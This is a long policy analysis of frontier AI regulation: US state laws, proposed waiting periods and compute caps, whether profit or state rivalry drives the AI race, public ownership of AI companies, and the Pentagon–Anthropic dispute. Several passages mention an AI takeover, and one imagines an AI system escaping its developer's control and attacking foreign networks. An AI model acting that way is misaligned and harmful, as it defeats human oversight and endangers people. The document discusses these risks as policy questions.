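Most of the binding American rules come from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers and gives companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must also publish frameworks, but have only 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

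These laws make some voluntary practices mandatory, so a company no longer puts itself at a disadvantage by adopting them. They do little to slow development, because a developer can publish a framework, report incidents promptly and still build models as fast as it likes. The fines are also small. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, and Anthropic took in that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Bad publicity or a lawsuit that uses the published documents would probably worry a company more.

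The White House wants to replace state AI laws with a federal standard, without creating a new regulator. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the proposal as not yet enacted. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei wants federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could go further. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages in which Amodei adds that complying with a safety law shouldn't protect a company from being sued for harm it causes through carelessness. Mowshowitz agrees on both points.

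Anthropic's own lobbying had looked rather different six weeks earlier, on 16 October, when Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) compared the bill with other proposals. Under the leaked draft, evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by proving to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

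Amodei's November principles are stricter than the October draft on all three points. They call for government or licensed testers, let the government block a model through an administrative process, and leave states free to do more in most areas. The October draft may have been a guess at what Congress would pass, or the criticism may have changed Anthropic's position. Anthropic's next bill will be better evidence of what the company is prepared to accept than either document.

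The standard of proof matters because the danger is hard to measure. Suppose tests suggest a 5% chance that a model would help someone cause a catastrophe. Few judges would call that an imminent catastrophic risk, even though most people would refuse to board an aeroplane with the same chance of crashing. Lifland expects any power to block models to lead to disputed judgements because the science of risk assessment is so poor, but would still rather have the government make those judgements than the companies.

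### What a speed limit would have to measure

Nobody can measure the pace of AI research directly, so a law would have to limit something inspectors can check, such as when a company may use a new model or how much compute it may use for research. Lifland estimates what two waiting periods would achieve, as do Gould and Bostock (2026) in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (ASI is artificial superintelligence). Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate the effect of a cap on research compute in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*.

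| Limit | What inspectors must check | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait before each new frontier model helps with capability research | When training ended, and what staff use the model for | 2 weeks to fully automated AI research, 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland); 37 days to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
| The same wait, lasting 60 to 90 days | The same | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months (Lifland); 126 days to superintelligence for a 60-day wait (Gould and Bostock) |
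| At most 15% of compute for capability research | What every chip is doing | About a year to the "intelligence explosion", when AI rapidly improves itself (Larsen and Dean) |

The estimates all come from the AI Futures Project or use its model, so their rough agreement doesn't independently confirm them. Lifland also stresses how uncertain they are.

A 60-day wait for each new model delays superintelligence by more than 60 days in total, but by less than 60 days per model, because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that there are six more generations of Claude between the start of rapid self-improvement and a critical level of capability. Even if all research stopped during each 14-day wait, six waits would add only 84 days. Häggström compares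 Anthropic's offer to slowing a car from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop.

The wait would also be easy to weaken. Amodei would apply it to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could avoid it by training a series of models that were each only slightly better than the last. Lifland's estimate for the longer wait generously assumes it covers every small improvement. Anthropic's version allows safety research during the wait, so an inspector would have to distinguish that research from capability research, even though some work, such as a better method for detecting errors in a model's code, serves both.

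Larsen and Dean face the same difficulty in capping compute. They want each company to log every job on its chips, sort the jobs into capability research and everything else, and publish the totals after an independent auditor has checked them. Any work that improves capabilities would count as capability research, even if it also made models safer. Jobs that serve customers would count too if they produce training data, because otherwise a company could use them to do research.

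In their illustration, a company cuts capability research from 64% of its compute to 19% and raises the share that serves customers from 19% to 51%. A cap has an advantage over delaying releases because the company can sell much more of its present AI, provided that customers want it, and use the income to meet its commitments to cloud suppliers. Investors who need revenue soon might accept a cap more easily than a rule that delayed the release of a finished model.

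A cap on the share of compute a company can use for capability research still lets that research grow with the company's total compute. A company with a million chips could use 150,000 for capability research under a 15% cap. If it doubled its chips in a year, it could use 300,000. Small amounts of misreporting would matter too. If the company used its full 15% and also passed off another 5% of its compute as safety work while using it to improve capabilities, it would be using a third more compute for capability research than the law allowed.

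Hiding whole data centres would be harder for some companies than for others. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, so an auditor could compare their logs with the suppliers' invoices. Google mostly uses its own chips, so an auditor would need purchase records, data on electricity use or access to the buildings. Embedded evaluators could help by asking staff what a computing job was for. Amodei cites the precedent of banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee.

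Lifland prefers a compute cap to Amodei's fifth principle, which would block models whose safety had not kept pace with their capabilities. A cap is easier to enforce because auditors mostly have to count compute, while inspectors applying Amodei's principle have to judge whether a model is safe enough. But a cap slows careful and careless companies equally and gives them no reason to do better safety work. A law could combine the two by raising a company's cap once it satisfied its evaluators, but the evaluators would then have to make the same difficult judgement about safety.

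Larsen and Dean think a year's delay would probably be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use the year to arrange something more durable. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China, so a cap that delayed only those companies by a year could use up their whole lead.

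## Whether the pressure comes from capitalism or from rivalry itself

An American law can slow American companies while Chinese ones carry on. How much this matters depends on why developers are racing. If they race mainly because their owners want profit, a country could slow AI by changing who owns the companies or how they make money. But if states and organisations would race anyway, because each fears a rival with stronger AI, new owners would face much the same pressure.

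Competition between companies is both a form of rivalry and a part of capitalism, so it can't show which of the two causes the pressure. Better evidence would come from organisations that race without expecting a profit, and from companies that seek profit without a serious rival. Both kinds of case are rare in AI. Ferguson (2026), a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution, describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers.

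### Why a company might want AGI more than a government does

The journalist Garrison Lovely argues that companies pursue human-level AI much harder than governments would, because replacing paid workers with machines could raise profits enormously. In an article he excerpts in Obsolete's *My Cover Story in Jacobin*, he describes an obedient AGI as capitalists' dream worker, since it would need no wages and could not unionize. A government also wants growth and military strength, but it must weigh these goals against stability and popular support. It is also more likely to bear the consequences of a disaster, which a company could leave to everyone else.

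Suppose an AI system that costs $10 million a year to run could replace 1,000 workers who each earn $60,000 a year. Their employer would save $50 million a year. If the government taxes profits at 20% and wages at 25%, it would gain $10 million in profit tax but lose $15 million in income tax. If it also paid each worker $20,000 in benefits, it would be $25 million worse off overall. If three-quarters of the workers quickly found jobs at the same pay, it would come out slightly ahead. A finance ministry would therefore care a great deal about what happened to the workers, though the employer need not. A government with a dangerous rival might still decide that AGI was worth the money.

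Lovely also finds it telling that the leading laboratories are all companies. This is weak evidence, because the country with the strongest technology industry is also a market economy. Profit also doesn't explain well who started the race. According to Khreiche (2020), in *Book Review*, the 2019 Marxist book *Inhuman Power* cites a count of 45 AGI projects worldwide, only a small share of the AI industry. Most companies were then building narrow tools, such as systems for choosing advertisements. Prominent AGI projects included OpenAI, whose founders set it up as a charity partly because they didn't want Google to reach AGI first, and the Human Brain Project, which the European Union funded. Profit better explains the huge sums invested once general models began to sell.

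The promise of AGI also helps companies raise those sums. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argued in 2025 that a breakthrough that always seems near keeps investors paying for more computing power. The promise can also excuse present harms. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, has dismissed worries about data centres' emissions because, he says, AI is more likely than people to solve climate change. And if AGI seems inevitable, because another company will build it whenever one holds back, governments have an excuse to do nothing. The institute's low opinion of the models now looks mistaken, but its argument about who gains from the promise doesn't depend on that opinion.

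An August 2026 essay on Schneier on Security distinguishes AI's technical faults from problems of market incentives. In its main example, an AI assistant saves a doctor time. With the same technology, the doctor could spend longer with each patient, or the practice's managers could give one doctor five times as many patients and dismiss the other four. The essay also argues that nothing technical forces frontier companies to keep retraining their models at the largest possible scale.

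The essay recommends making companies pay for their energy use and environmental damage, taxing their profits and enforcing antitrust law strictly. It opposes pauses on the grounds that they leave the underlying incentives unchanged. Charging companies for pollution would correct an externality, whoever their rivals were. But strict antitrust enforcement would probably keep more companies in the race, which makes a disaster more likely in most of the formal models. The remedies address worries about how companies use AI and share its profits much better than worries about losing control of it.

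### Capital and machine intelligence

Marxists have a more general explanation for the hurry. They argue that a company that doesn't improve its machines will lose to competitors that improve theirs, so its owners must keep reinvesting their profits. *Inhuman Power*, by Nick Dyer-Witheford, Atle Mikkola Kjøsen and James Steinhoff, applies this argument to AI. The book expects AI to become something every business needs, as railways and electricity did. Unlike those technologies, it could eventually do the workers' thinking as well.

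Dyer-Witheford told Justie, in *The Rise of AI-Capitalism*, that AI could reverse the beginnings of industrial capitalism. Landowners and employers once drove people off the land and into factories. With AI, owners would stop needing workers over the course of centuries. He thought the danger was more a loss of power than a sudden loss of jobs, because workers nobody needs can't get much by striking. He recommended refusing AI now, through strikes, protests and campaigns against surveillance, to give people a chance to govern it collectively.

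Dyer-Witheford also said that governments help the large AI companies because they want AI for national security. *Inhuman Power* is therefore weak evidence against the view that the pressure comes from rivalry itself, since the capitalism it describes includes states that fear one another.

Nick Land, a British philosopher associated with neoreaction, an anti-democratic movement, goes further and treats capitalism and AI as a single process. In *The Teleological Identity of Capitalism and Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he said that this idea had guided all his work for twenty years. He compared research on self-organising machines with the belief that markets work best when nobody controls them. His later essay *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* describes a loop in which commerce and industry keep stimulating each other, with no purpose except more growth, and calls people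 the loop's "temporary host, not its master".

The finances of AI companies fit this picture fairly well, because sales pay for chips and chips make better products to sell. But Land also writes that anything able to keep feeding this acceleration must by its nature be capital. If a communist state built AGI faster than any company, Land could call the state's programme capital. Because no outcome could contradict this claim, it is little help in predicting what a change of ownership would do. Tyler, in *The Future Takes Care of Itself*, objects that the theory also hides the laws, labour and class conflicts through which people shape capitalism. A theory that leaves these out also leaves out most of the ways to change capitalism.

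Land was more specific in *A Conversation with Nick Land (Part 2)*, where he described capitalism to Lê as the exploitation of a coordination problem. In northern Italy, the city-states couldn't agree on anything, so an engineer with a new weapon could always find a buyer who wanted an advantage over the others. He said China had been extremely good at stopping capitalism until foreign powers humiliated it. If the West collapsed and China no longer had competitors, he would expect its government to contain capitalism again.

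Lê, who interviewed Land, disagreed and thought that politics could only speed capitalism up or slow it down. But if Land is right, profit-seeking goes unchecked only because states compete. He would regret an end to that competition, but his argument supports the view that an agreement between states could bring AI under control.

### Would another system behave differently?

Critics made a simpler objection to Lovely. The Soviet Union had no capitalists, but it built nuclear weapons, biological weapons and space rockets. In 1980 it spent a larger share of its output on research and development than the United States did. It was not noticeably more careful either. Anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979, and a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in 1986. Lovely replied that he had described the world as it is and had not tried to predict what another system would do. The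 philosopher David Chalmers had already told him that socialist societies would also feel strong pressure to build AGI.

Some of the critics accepted that capitalism probably makes AI advance faster. A central planner could in theory spend 20% of national output on chips, but the officials who approved the purchase would gain little more from it than anyone else, while an investor who buys chips keeps the return. On this view, the profit motive speeds up the race, but a country would still enter it without that motive.

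In the 1980s the Reagan administration started the Strategic Computing Initiative, an ambitious AI programme, because it wanted new military capabilities and feared that Japan would dominate the field. It also hoped to create business opportunities. The AI Now Institute says the programme spent $1 billion of public money and failed by its own standards. Rivalry was enough to start the programme, but it did not produce a budget anything like today's. Allowing for inflation, Anthropic spent roughly as much as the whole programme every two months in early 2026 on developing future models.

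Companies can also profit from rivalry between states, so they have a reason to encourage it. Just after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* cites the advertisement as an example of a story that serves the companies. The AI Now Institute argues that the race with China brings companies support from their own government and perhaps from others.

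It also brings military customers. At the start of 2024, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all opposed military use of their AI. Within a year all four had changed course, according to Jacobin's *How Big Tech Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Bombs* (2026), which attributes the change to the prospect of Pentagon money. But a company can exaggerate a real threat, and China does want to lead in AI.

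Lovely now gives rivalry between states a larger role. In his 2026 book, which he outlines in his newsletter, Obsolete, he treats economic and geopolitical competition as separate parts of the problem of making AI safe. He thinks people often invoke foreign enemies cynically, and that doing so makes the race real.

When profit and rivalry conflict, profit sometimes wins. In July 2025 the Trump administration published an AI plan with the slogan "Winning the Race". Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) recounts that the administration had also decided to let Nvidia resume selling certain chips to China, which angered national security experts. A government that cared only about staying ahead would probably not have allowed those sales. Chinese officials then discouraged their own companies from buying the chips, even though the companies wanted them.

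### The atomic bomb as a race without a market

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, shows that a race can run without profit. The American government paid for it and was its only customer. DuPont, the chemical company that built the project's plutonium plant, accepted a fee of one dollar above its costs.

American scientists' fear of a German bomb peaked in mid-1942, according to *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* (Wellerstein, 2015). In June the physicist Arthur Compton warned that Germany could be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American ones would be ready. He had no intelligence about German work and assumed that the Germans knew as much as he did. They did know what was possible, but around the same time they decided that a bomb would take an immense effort and that nobody else was likely to succeed, so they gave it low priority.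 Compton's fear seems to have been genuine, though it also helped him argue for speeding up his own project.

By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German nuclear programme was making no real progress, and had told the Americans. In January 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, agreed that a German atomic bomb was unlikely. But he refused to rely on that conclusion until someone had explained away every sign to the contrary.

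A hypothetical calculation shows why such a rule is hard to satisfy. Suppose Groves thought that a German bomb would do 1,000 times as much harm as continuing his own project, and that continuing would prevent the greater harm. He would continue as long as he put the chance of a German bomb above 0.1%. Even intelligence that lowered his estimate from 50% to 1% would not change his decision. A government that feared a rival's AGI as much would need similarly strong proof that the rival had stopped.

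The project's purpose changed as the German threat faded. In February 1944 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told a few members of Congress that America was probably in a race with the enemy. By June he described the race in the past tense. The physicist Joseph Rotblat remembered Groves saying over dinner in March that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. In November the scientist leading the search for German bomb research concluded that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon.

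Rotblat left at Christmas, and Wellerstein writes that he was the only scientist at the Los Alamos laboratory to do so. The others tested the first bomb on 16 July 1945, ten weeks after Germany surrendered. *Rotblat Account* gives several reasons why they stayed. The most common was curiosity about whether the calculations were right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. Rotblat thought most were content to let someone else decide how to use their work.

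The Manhattan Project is good evidence that people will hurry to build something very dangerous without expecting a profit. It doesn't show what happens when rivalry ends, because the war with Japan continued after Germany's defeat and Groves already saw the Soviet Union as a rival. Curiosity and ambition also kept people at work, and AI researchers would have both under any system of ownership.

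Continuing to race after a rival has stopped can also create a real rival. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) argues that the Soviets could not have stolen American secrets and built their own bomb so quickly if the United States had not rushed to build one. According to the CERN Courier, many Manhattan Project scientists already feared such an arms race in 1944, but few asked whether they should continue. *Are you really in a race?* finds the same mistake in the late 1950s, when Americans hurried to build missiles because they wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was ahead.

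The Manhattan Project also helps show how much profit adds to the pressure. At its 1944 peak, the project took about 0.4% of American output. The nearly $700 billion that the largest cloud companies planned to spend on capacity in 2026 is about 2%. Not all of that is for frontier AI, but investors have committed a larger share of output to data centres than the government committed to the bomb during a world war.

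### China's mixed system

China's government has much more power over companies, which makes the country useful for comparing the two explanations, but rivalry between its provinces complicates the comparison. In 2017 the government announced a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Its usual method, according to UnHerd, is to help many companies start and let provinces compete to meet national growth targets. Z.ai, for example, has taken money from investment funds belonging to several Chinese cities. A provincial official may back a local AI company to do better than the province next door, which has little to do with rivalry with America.

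Chinese developers also face ordinary market pressure. Several have shareholders or venture capital investors, and they compete hard on price. In May 2024, soon after DeepSeek released a cheap model, Alibaba cut the price of one of its own models by 97%. A company that is behind has a commercial reason to give models away, and American limits on chip sales have given Chinese developers a reason to make them small. The essay on Schneier on Security is therefore only partly right to present China's small, free models as the product of a different political and economic system.

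Some observers think the Chinese Communist Party wants narrow tools such as facial recognition more than it wants AGI. If so, the push towards AGI in China may come more from companies than from the Party. DeepSeek's founder, for example, has named AGI as his goal.

State power has not made Chinese developers more careful about the most extreme risks, at least by the standards used for American companies. METR counted twelve companies with published safety frameworks in 2025, and none was Chinese. Chinese developers also release the weights of strong models, which nobody can take back if a model turns out to be dangerous. But since 2023, Chinese companies have had to pass a security assessment that covers political content before offering a chatbot to the public. So the state can make companies test and wait, but it has used this power most clearly against the risks that worry the Communist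 Party.

On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. The draft would limit companies' ability to run certain models on computers abroad, AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. It would not restrict foreigners who use the models through a website, app or programming interface. Technology already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licensing. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*.

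The commerce ministry named preventing misuse as one aim. But foreign criminals can also misuse a model through a website, although the company can watch for abuse there and close their accounts. Chinese companies value their foreign customers and the wide use of their free models, and the exemptions protect both. A government concerned only with denying technology to its rivals would probably have left fewer gaps. The draft suggests that Beijing is trying to guard its technology without taking much business from its companies, and Washington's decision on Nvidia's chips was a similar compromise.

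### What the two governments agreed

The United States and China began to discuss the race directly in the autumn of 2026. After a summit in September, the American government announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, Axios reported. Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's column *The AI arms race has a new front*, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control".

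The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. In November 2024, by contrast, the White House's written account of Joe Biden's meeting with Xi recorded that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The new promise would cover far more decisions, but either side could later deny having made it.

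None of the public accounts describes a limit on training or on the speed of research, or a way for one country to inspect the other's data centres. The incident channel could still help if an AI system escaped its developer's control and attacked networks abroad, because a quick explanation might stop the other government from treating it as a deliberate attack. But the channel depends on each side reporting honestly, and neither could use it to confirm that the other had slowed down.

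Lovely takes more hope from the Nuclear Freeze movement of the 1980s, which he credits with pushing Ronald Reagan to change course on arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limits even though they remained rivals and American companies still made weapons for profit. But inspectors could count missiles, and it is harder to tell what a data centre is being used for.

### Taking away profit or rivalry

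The two accounts make different predictions about what would happen if only one of the motives disappeared.

| Change | If profit is the main driver | If rivalry is the main driver |
|---|---|---|
| Profit goes, rivalry stays | Spending falls sharply. Developers put less effort into replacing workers and take longer over tests. | Developers hurry almost as much as before, with more secrecy and more military work. |
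| Rivalry goes, profit stays | The remaining developer still automates jobs and neglects harm to other people. | Development slows and tests take longer, even though the owners still want profit. |

The Manhattan Project and the founding of OpenAI as a charity suggest that developers would still hurry if they had rivals but no profit motive. But they would probably have much less money. Governments would have to raise hundreds of billions of dollars a year from taxpayers. A frightened government might do so, but others might settle for fewer chips, which would slow research even if developers were in just as much of a hurry.

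If AI companies still sought profit but had no rivals, the effect would depend on who would suffer from a disaster. The hypothetical developer that skipped a month of safety tests would have done so even without rivals, because most of the damage would fall on other people. In Gan's model, where a catastrophe also destroys the laboratories, ending competition between them removed most of the danger. A company without rivals might therefore be careful about losing control of its AI, if it believed in the danger, but still do little about lost jobs or damage it would never have to pay for.

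A treaty between the United States and China would not by itself create that situation. If it limited only what the two governments did, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would still compete for the same customers, and companies that had won public money by warning about China would have a reason to accuse China of cheating.

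## Government ownership and command of AI companies

A government can take private profit out of AI without a treaty, by acquiring shares in the companies, giving them orders or taking them over. American politicians and writers proposed all of these in 2026, and often called them all nationalisation. But a state that owns a whole company can dismiss its managers, whereas one with 5% of the shares can rarely overrule them.

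### Five forms of control

| Form | Who decides | Who pays | Rivalry at home | Rivalry abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority shareholding | Managers, with the state voting as one shareholder | Taxpayers if the state buys the shares, existing shareholders if it takes them | Continues | Continues |
| Utility-style control | Managers, under a regulator that sets prices and approves investment | Customers | Ends where each utility has its own territory | Continues |
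| Compulsory orders | The state on the matter it orders, managers on the rest | The company, unless the state pays for what it orders | Continues | Continues, and is often the reason for the order |
| Full nationalisation | Ministers or a public board | Taxpayers if owners receive compensation, owners if they don't | Continues if the state keeps the companies separate | Continues |
| One merged project | The government, probably through its security agencies | Taxpayers, perhaps with private partners | Ends among the members | Continues and may intensify |

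Foreign rivals remain in every row of the table, and they affect how careful a public owner would be. The hypothetical developer discussed earlier could spend a month on safety tests that would prevent $200 million of expected damage. Waiting would cost it $150 million in profit, $100 million of which would go to a rival.

If the state owned this developer and the rival was domestic, the country would lose only $50 million by waiting, so a government that cared about its citizens would wait. With a foreign rival, the country would lose the whole $150 million. Waiting would still be worthwhile if all the damage fell at home. But if half of it fell abroad, a government that counted only its own citizens would put the benefit of waiting at $100 million, less than the $150 million loss, and release the model. National ownership can therefore correct the externality only for damage at home.

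### A public share of the profits

The Trump administration already held shares in many companies before it turned to AI. American Action Forum's *AI Brought to You by the Feds* counts direct stakes in more than a dozen. The first was a "golden share" in US Steel, a special share that usually carries a veto over certain decisions. The administration acquired the stakes through the Defense Production Act and the CHIPS Act, which subsidises chip factories, and by converting government loans into shares. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, cites a broader Cato Institute count of about 20 companies, including Intel and IBM.

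On 5 June 2026 Trump said the government might also take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) pointed out that no legal mechanism for this existed. Altman had already been suggesting a government stake to officials for months. *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (Reuters, 2026) relayed a July Financial Times report that OpenAI had discussed handing over 5% of its shares and had proposed that other American AI companies do the same.

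That stake would have been worth about $42.6 billion, according to Mike Masnick's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (Techdirt, 2026). Masnick attacks Republicans who call Democrats socialists while their own president collects shares in private companies. He also doubts that the public would receive the money, and sees the plan as the president demanding a cut in return for leaving the companies alone.

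The timing makes this suspicion reasonable, because in June the government had held back the best models of both Anthropic and OpenAI. A company in that position has a good reason to make the government a shareholder. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, argue that the companies expect to get back more than they give, through policies that protect the state's new investment. (This Sanders is Nathan Sanders, not the senator.)

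This conflict of interest grows with the size of the stake. If blocking a release cut OpenAI's July value of $852 billion by a tenth, a government with a 5% stake would lose about $4 billion, which it would hardly notice. A government with half of the shares would lose about $43 billion. A government with enough shares for real control would therefore have a strong financial reason not to use that control for caution.

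Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of the big AI companies. His bill, the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, would impose a one-time tax, payable in shares, on AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders is concerned with control as much as money. He writes that AI could one day operate independently of people, with catastrophic consequences, and asks who will own and control that future.

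The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Bill Summary* proposes that a seven-member commission vote the shares. The president would nominate the members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. The commission would use its votes to block decisions that hurt the public. Companies with both AI and other businesses would have to separate the two, so that Google, for example, couldn't keep its AI out of reach inside a larger group.

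Half of the votes is enough to block a proposal that needs a majority but not to pass one. At Anthropic the bill would also have to displace the founders, who hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A commission whose only role was to block proposals might be a useful brake, but this one would also manage a fund meant to pay people, which Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* values at $7 trillion.

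The bill promises every citizen at least $1,000, according to R Street Institute's *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence*. Paying 340 million people would take $340 billion, or nearly 5% of the fund. If Anthropic paid all its shareholders 5% of its value at the listing price, it would need $75 billion a year, more than its annualised third-quarter revenue. The commission could instead sell shares, or pay only when profits allowed. Either way, the payments would depend on the companies' growth, and hundreds of millions of voters would be waiting for them. The bill might therefore replace investors' pressure for quick returns with similar pressure from the public.

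Sanders's office says that the companies, not the federal government, would bear the losses if their value fell. The government would have paid nothing for the shares, but a fund that owned half of the companies would still bear half of any fall in their value.

Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms* reports that the bill has little chance in a Republican Congress, though Vice President JD Vance said Trump supports giving Americans a stake in AI companies and prefers "pre-distribution" to handing out cash. Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks objected that nationalisation would make companies and government merge faster, and that America could beat China and still end up with Chinese-style social control.

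In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), Adam Thierer rejects both outright government ownership, which he calls "hard" nationalisation, and equity stakes (even small ones) or profit-sharing, which he calls "soft". He argues that markets are a process of discovery in which many firms try different products and methods and learn from the results which ones work. Once the government is a part-owner, officials have to decide which firms and technical approaches deserve support. He prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to every industry.

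Thierer's argument is strong for most AI products. If a company sells a poor tool for searching case law, lawyers stop paying for it and nobody else suffers much. The argument is weaker for a system that might take over computer networks, because customers would discover that fault only through the disaster. Thierer also says little to distinguish a state that holds 5% of every AI company and never votes its shares from one that chooses which companies to favor, although the first would hardly disturb the market process he describes.

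### Control through prices and orders

An August essay on Schneier on Security proposes nationalising OpenAI and Anthropic only if the markets reject them first, and then dividing each company in two. The research side would become something like a national laboratory, answerable to Congress. The computing side would become a utility with local or regional owners and strict rules on what it could charge. Executives and investors would get no golden parachutes, and researchers would receive civil-service pay. According to the essay, nationalisation would save money because a public agency wouldn't need to keep doing ever larger training runs to impress investors.

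Without those savings, the cost would be hard to bear. All federal research spending comes to $200 billion a year, according to the essay. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of nearly a fifth of that total. A public laboratory could spend less if the country accepted falling behind the frontier. The essay's condition also looks unlikely to be met for now, since investors paid a record sum for Anthropic's shares three months after the essay was published.

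Regulating AI developers like utilities would ease their fear of a bad year, because regulators normally let a utility charge enough to earn a set return on what it has built. But this also gives the utility a reason to build more, an incentive the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson described in 1962. A utility that is allowed to earn 9% and can raise money at 7% gains $760 million a year from a $38 billion data centre, whether or not customers need it. A regulator could counter this incentive by refusing permission for new data centres, but it would then in effect be setting the pace of AI development.

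The state can also command a company without owning any of it. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, an American president can make the government a priority customer for goods needed for national security, and can punish companies that refuse. Forever Wars' *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy* describes the act's two main limits. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. A year later Congress let the president's power to requisition property under the act expire.

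### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A dispute over Claude in 2026 tested how far the government can command AI companies. In July 2025 the defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. OpenAI, Google and xAI received similar contracts. The department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", including its most sensitive military and intelligence work. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

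Governments and developers each have a reasonable case for deciding how the state may use an AI model. Elected governments are supposed to decide how an army fights, and a general wouldn't want a supplier to veto an operation. But a developer may know better than its customer where a model is unreliable, and surveillance law predates machines that can read everyone's messages.

On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act if Amodei did not accept the department's terms by that Friday. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, argued that whether this was legal depended on exactly what the government demanded, and that the act's ambiguities helped both sides. For example, an order to deliver the existing Claude ahead of other customers is closer to the act's usual purpose than an order to train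 a new Claude without its restrictions. Warren and Kim, Democratic senators on the committee that oversees the act, objected in *Warren, Kim Statement on Reports Secretary Hegseth May Use DPA* that Congress had passed it to mobilise the economy in emergencies.

Anthropic did not give way. The government had threatened to compel the company to supply Claude, but instead shut it out. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), on 27 February and 3 March Trump and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, told every federal agency to permanently stop using its products, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

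There were two designations under two statutes, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief, so the case split between two courts.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Federal district court, California | Blocks the first designation for the time being |
| 8 April | Federal appeals court, Washington | Refuses to pause the second |
| Late August | Federal district court, California | Finds the first to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech |
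| 25 September | Federal appeals court, Washington | Upholds the second by two votes to one |

The April decision came two weeks after the Californian one, and the judges in Washington were much more sympathetic to the government, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026). MeriTalk reported that they weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war. At a hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer replied that a department that disliked Claude could decline to buy it. He added that the label normally goes to companies from countries the United States regards as adversaries, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

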